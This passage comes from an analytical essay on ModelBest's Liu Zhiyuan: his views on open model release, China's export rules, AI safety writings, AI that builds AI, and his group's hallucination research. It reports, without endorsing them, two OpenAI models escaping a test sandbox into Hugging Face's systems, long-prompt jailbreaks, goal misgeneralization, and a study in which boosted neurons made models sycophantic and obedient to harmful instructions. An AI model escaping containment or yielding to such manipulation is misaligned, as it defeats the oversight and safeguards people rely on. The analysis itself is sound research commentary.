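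Skills such as finding software flaws should fit into small models more easily than detailed specialist knowledge, so the danger will not spread evenly. The five tests behind the Densing Law do not measure dangerous abilities. The MiniCPM models released so far are well below the frontier, so this argument is mainly about what Liu's policy would permit in a few years.

Liu's company, ModelBest, also gains from openness. It makes models but not hardware, so any manufacturer that tries MiniCPM might pay ModelBest to adapt it to a particular chip or robot. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers gives up much more by publishing the weights. Liu's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who don't have the same interest.

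### What other defenders of openness reply

Chinese-language searches turn up no comment by Liu on the misuse of open models or on Beijing's plans to curb them. Tang Jie, the founder of the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), wrote in a 2026 memo to staff that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The idea is that many independent people find flaws faster than one small team. The Next Web notes that Zhipu also profits from openness, because its models have spread by being free.

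Zhipu soon cited an example from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but commercial closed models refused because the records contained real attack code and passwords. The staff instead ran Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that might have taken days, according to IT之家's *智谱：开源即模型可以被自主部署、随时调用* (2026), which relays Zhipu's account.

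The incident shows that defenders may need a model they control and that closed models are not automatically safe, but it doesn't establish that open release helps defenders more than attackers. Closed developers could meet much of the defenders' need by giving approved security teams a version that refuses less.

Yuyuan Tantian (2026), in *模型开源，力破西方偏见*, a commentary from China's state broadcaster, adds that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models and build protections without waiting for the supplier. This helps users who install the improved version, but an attacker can keep the old one. The commentary proposes open release only for basic abilities, limited release for some advanced ones, and access controls and safety tests for dangerous ones.

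### Open and closed models in China

In 2024 the Chinese dispute over open models was mostly about business. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said that open models made little sense and that closed ones would extend their lead. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the security company 360, called it "nonsense" to claim that open models were inferior. Caixin placed ModelBest on the open side with Alibaba, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the start-up 01.AI. Baidu released open models in June 2025.

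By 2026 the argument had moved to national security. In July, Potkin (2026) reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but in the same speech he asked for security and control. Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

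The draft rules of 16 October are milder than the July report suggested. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, but excludes anything already public through open release or academic papers. New open releases of restricted technology would need a licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The thresholds include 2 trillion parameters, 10²⁶ training operations and a place among the world's ten most capable models, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, published in October. According to the same source, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered under the interim rules and then released models openly.

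Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version had appeared by early December. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, but is not doing so. An automatic licence is easy to obtain, but it gives officials a procedure they could later tighten.

DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that sets limits on its own releases. Before releasing a model's weights, it will test the model without its external safeguards and compare it with the strongest open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open one in an area can follow the standard release procedure. Stronger models need closer analysis and an ethics committee's approval, and those that match the leading closed models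 also need a demonstrated margin of safety.

Neither set of rules would currently hinder ModelBest much. Its MiniCPM models are a tiny fraction of the size threshold, and the ministry says that light deployment on devices falls outside the controls. The draft could still cover a small model trained on data that the state classes as important. Efficiency plays little part in either approach. At Liu's claimed rate, a model with about 185 billion parameters would match today's 2-trillion-parameter models within a year and fall far below the size threshold. Under DeepSeek's comparison, a phone-sized model would also count as routine if it only equalled an older open model that needs a data centre, even though many more people could run the smaller one.

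## What he has said about AI risk, regulation and AI that builds AI

Liu's fullest statements on AI risk are in two texts he co-signed in the May 2024 issue of the Chinese *Journal of Computer Research and Development*. One is an editorial on large models and safety, and the other is the article on language models and society by Chen, Liu and Sun. In his own recent talks, he has said more about AI that builds AI, which he regards as the mark of an intelligence revolution.

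### An editorial on safety

The editorial, *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), whose title means roughly "Large models, good and evil at once", introduces a special issue of twelve papers. Its five authors are Hu Songlin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Li Juanzi of Tsinghua, Qin Bing of the Harbin Institute of Technology, Qiu Xipeng of Fudan University and Liu, who is listed last. They do not state who wrote which part, so Liu was willing to put his name to the editorial, but it is unclear which ideas came from him.

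Hu and colleagues argue that risk grows with capability. A large model can do many kinds of work, people are using it in more and more places, and it is turning from a tool into something that acts on its own. A chatbot's mistake misleads a reader, who may notice it, but a model that controls a robot acts on the mistake at once. They conclude that developers can no longer treat safety as a by-product of software and have to build it first, as a foundation.

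For the worst case they cite the 2023 statement that ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also take up Hinton's doubt that a less intelligent species can really control a more intelligent one. They call this "Hinton's question" and treat it as unanswered. Hinton was still raising it in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*

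The doubt rests on an analogy with animals. People do keep some control over experts who know more than they do, through rival experts, inspections and the law, but human experts think at human speed and nobody can copy them by the thousand. Hu and colleagues contrasted OpenAI's creation of a team to control superintelligent systems, which was promised 20 per cent of the company's computing power, with how little researchers still understood about how large models acquire their abilities. OpenAI dissolved that team the month the editorial appeared.

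They also cite a mathematical result that a long enough prompt can break any aligned model. The result applies to behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible, so it doesn't rule out a method that removes the behaviour completely. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of cryptography, proposed a different approach at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2026, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026). Engineers would write an exact specification, then write the program, then prove that the program meets the specification, with AI doing much of the proving. This could make software far more reliable, but nobody knows how to write "follows human values" as an exact specification.

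### Where the editorial locates the risk

Hu and colleagues trace unsafe behaviour to four stages in a model's life cycle. The first is data collection. Training text contains prejudice, errors and a growing amount of unchecked AI output. Developers cannot just delete everything unpleasant, because crime novels and legal files help a model tell good from evil.

Pre-training, the second stage, teaches the model to produce likely sentences, which can be false. Alignment, the third, is meant to make the model helpful, harmless and honest, but these aims can conflict. For example, an overly accommodating model will agree with a user who is wrong. Good examples for alignment training are scarce, and the reward may not measure what people want. A model may also learn a goal that fits the training cases but produces the wrong behavior elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In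 the fourth stage, use, malicious users can attack the model, and the filters around it miss some harmful text and block some harmless requests.

A developer cannot make a model safe with a filter at the end, because the causes are spread over four stages. The account explains false and offensive output well, but it explains much less about how people might lose control of a very capable system, the subject of the editorial's gravest warnings. Goal misgeneralization, the closest link between the two, gets only a brief mention.

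The editorial ends by describing a society in which people and AI live side by side. The five authors write that harmony in such a society may require agreement among people, alignment of values between one AI and another, and alignment in both directions between people and AI. They do not define alignment in both directions. It could mean that people learn how AI systems reason and adjust their expectations, or that people give weight to what the systems value. The second reading goes much further, and it fits badly with the authors' next wish, to shut the large model in a "cage" of human values, because a cage constrains only the model.

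### Four dangers to society

The other text is easier to connect with Liu, who helped shape it and is its corresponding author. Chen and colleagues focus on how people and institutions will use language models, and they describe four dangers.

The first danger is polluted information. Models make falsehoods easy to produce and increasingly lifelike, so the authors expect the problem to become harder to regulate. The second danger is a redistribution of power. They cite OpenAI's estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent. The gains would go mainly to those with the data and computing power to build models. They also recall the Luddites, who fought the mechanization of textile work in nineteenth-century England.

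The third danger is gaps in ethics and law. Existing rules assume a human author, so it is unclear who owns what a model writes or who is responsible for the damage it does. The fourth, ideological security, is the most specifically Chinese. American companies had trained most of the leading models, mainly on English text, and the authors fear that these models carry political bias, make errors about China, collect Chinese users' data and could serve foreign propaganda. They cite studies that found that models made factual errors about China and tended to associate Muslims with violence. Those studies support the claim that models absorb bias from their training text, but they don't show that a model trained in China would be unbiased, since its text and human trainers would bring their own biases.

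None of the four involves a system that escapes human control. Liu therefore signed two texts in the same issue of a journal, one that takes extinction warnings seriously and one that leaves them out. They are compatible, because the article is about society and the editorial is about safety research, but they don't show how he would rank the dangers.

### Guiding the technology instead of blocking it

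Chen and colleagues compare regulation to flood control, citing the old Chinese idea that it is better to channel water than to dam it. They regard bans on ChatGPT as temporary measures by institutions that could not yet judge the risk. In the long run, they want law and technology to work together. Engineers, lawyers and ethicists would write rules for developers and users, while developers would test models for ethical and ideological risks, build restraints into them and add systems to detect attacks. To show how much work this takes, they note that OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more reliable after it finished training the model in August 2022.

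They also want China to have ChatGPT-level base models under its own control as soon as possible. A country that depends on a foreign service can lose access to it and cannot inspect how it works. But control by a Chinese company or the Chinese state would ease only the fear of foreign influence, not that of concentrated power. The policy would also benefit ModelBest.

The case for guiding AI rather than banning it is that a ban forfeits the benefits and leads people to use it in secret. This argument is strongest for harms that people can notice and correct, such as a false medical answer or an unfair hiring tool, and weaker where the first failure could be irreversible, as in the comparison with nuclear war. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the editorial names any result that should make a developer delay a model or stop training it.

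### How China's rules compare

China's approach to generative AI resembles the article's. Chen and colleagues cite the draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in April 2023. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, is considerably milder and took effect eight days before they submitted their article on 23 August.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, in force since August 2023 |
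|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective steps to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people |
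| Illegal output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed period for retraining |

The draft's first two requirements were nearly impossible to meet for a system that predicts likely words. The editorial makes the same point about pre-training. The Interim Measures exempt laboratories and companies that do not offer their models to the public in China. They give development and security equal weight and encourage independent innovation in algorithms, chips and software. They also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. The measures therefore contain provisions that match both the article's support for home-grown models and its concern about ideology. They came before the article, so it cannot have influenced them.

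Later rules have added to this approach. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata, which addresses the article's first danger. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises both state support for AI research and closer monitoring of risks. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, writes that the industry can develop sustainably only with a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel".

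The Interim Measures mainly regulate content, data and the duties of providers. They don't set a capability level at which a developer must stop, and they don't address Hinton's question. In September 2025 a national standards committee published a safety framework that includes a warning about loss of control, but the framework is not binding.

### Using AI to make AI

On a panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference on 12 June 2026, Liu said that the industrial revolution reached its height when people used machines to make machines, and that the intelligence revolution will reach its height when they use AI to make AI, according to 华夏时报's *AI制造AI？* (2026). He had raised the same idea in December 2025. He also told the panel that the point of the intelligence revolution is to replace mechanical, repetitive mental labour, 智东西 reported.

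Two other panellists doubted that a system could improve itself in isolation. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore accepted that AI might evolve by itself, but said that a weak system in a closed environment would rarely succeed. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua colleague of Liu's and founder of Shengshu, argued from information theory that self-improvement needs information from outside. A model that learns only from its own unchecked answers cannot tell which are wrong. Zhu would first build a general model with about 60 per cent of the desired ability, then improve it through scale and feedback from the real world.

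ModelBest's own results fit that view. The program ForgeKernel writes kernels, the small routines that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. In a 22.5-hour live broadcast that began on 30 October 2026, it tried to beat a kernel from DeepSeek without seeing DeepSeek's code. *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？* (2026), an admiring column on the business site TMTPost, reports that ForgeKernel's first correct version took 1,834 microseconds. After 42 rounds of revision, with no person writing any of the code, the time was down to 472 microseconds, against 518 for DeepSeek's kernel.

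Running each version on the chip provided the outside information that Zhu asks for, because it showed whether the result was right and how fast the version ran. Much of AI research has no such test. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on large models, told the same panel that the best models still trail the best researchers mainly in proposing hypotheses and in research taste.

The benefit of a faster kernel also depends on how much of a job's running time it takes up. ForgeKernel cut this kernel's running time by 8.9 per cent. If the kernel accounted for a fifth of a job's total time, the whole job would finish about 1.8 per cent sooner. Li Yuxuan, who leads ModelBest's work on self-improvement, accepts this way of judging progress and asks which steps of research AI has taken over, what share of the work they make up, and how much better the result is. By that measure, ForgeTrain may be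 more important. It is training software that AI wrote in about two days, starting from an empty folder, and ModelBest has used this approach to train its MiniCPM models since May 2026, according to TMTPost.

In their August 2026 staff letter, as published by 智东西, Liu and his co-founders present AI that builds AI as a future method of production that will keep lowering the cost of intelligence. They want models that decide, act and learn by themselves, and they imagine factories that repair and evolve themselves. They mention two protections for people: data would stay on the device, and robots would do the dangerous work in mines. They do not say how people would check a model built by other models.

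Others in the field connect self-improvement with danger. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, called it "feasible but uncontrollable" at the June conference, but also warned against exaggerating the threat, according to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which discusses an open letter calling for a temporary ban on superintelligence.

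Liu's industrial analogy leaves out the reason for concern about AI that builds AI. A model that trains another can pass on a mistaken goal that no person has examined, whereas a machine tool that makes another doesn't change what people use the new one for. If risk grows with capability, as Liu agreed in 2024, a method that makes capability grow faster also leaves less time to build the foundation he called for.

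Chinese-language searches for Liu's name together with AI safety or superintelligence found no warning of his own about self-improving AI and no open letter with his signature. In 智东西's published version of his July 2026 conversation with reporters, he discussed robots, chips and business but not AI risk. This silence is weak evidence of what he believes, because product launches and anniversary letters rarely deal with catastrophe. But the evidence that he supported the 2024 warnings therefore comes from joint texts.

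### What his group does about reliability

Liu has treated safety as a research problem since at least 2022. Meituan Technology Team's *Tsinghua University & Meituan Digital Life Joint Research Institute Academic Salon* announced a talk by him for 23 March 2022 on "ten key challenges" of large models. One was safety and ethics, and others concerned theory, design, computing costs and evaluation. His group's recent papers on safety mostly study hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently. These papers show what the group works on, but not what Liu thinks about catastrophic risk.

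*RLAIF-V*, which Liu co-authored and the team presented at a computer-vision conference in 2025, deals with models that describe things that are not in a picture. The model being trained writes several descriptions of the same image. A program splits each description into single claims, such as "there is a dog on the sofa", and turns them into yes-or-no questions, which an open model answers. The team then trains the first model to prefer descriptions with fewer rejected claims, and repeats the process with new descriptions as the model improves.

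The resulting model, with 7 billion parameters, mentioned non-existent objects 80.7 per cent less often than before and hallucinated 33.7 per cent less overall. The gap suggests that the method corrects invented objects much more easily than other mistakes. A version with 12 billion parameters learned from its own judgements and became more trustworthy than OpenAI's GPT-4V on the team's tests. This is a small example of AI helping to make AI more reliable. It works because checking one claim against a picture is easier than writing a whole description, but it would not catch an error that the judging model shares.

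*H-Neurons*, a December 2025 paper by Gao Cheng with Chen Huimin, Liu, Sun and others, looks for signs of hallucination inside language models. The team asked models the same factual questions many times and compared consistently right answers with consistently wrong ones. They then used a simple classifier to find the neurons, the network's basic computing units, whose activity best predicted a false answer. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of neurons were enough to predict false answers, even on kinds of question the classifier had not seen.

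The team then raised and lowered the activity of these neurons. Raising it made the models more willing to accept a false premise, to give up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and to follow harmful instructions. Hallucination and unsafe obedience may therefore both come from an excessive readiness to give users what they ask for. The same neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, before any alignment training, which supports the editorial's claim that some of the risk arises in pre-training.
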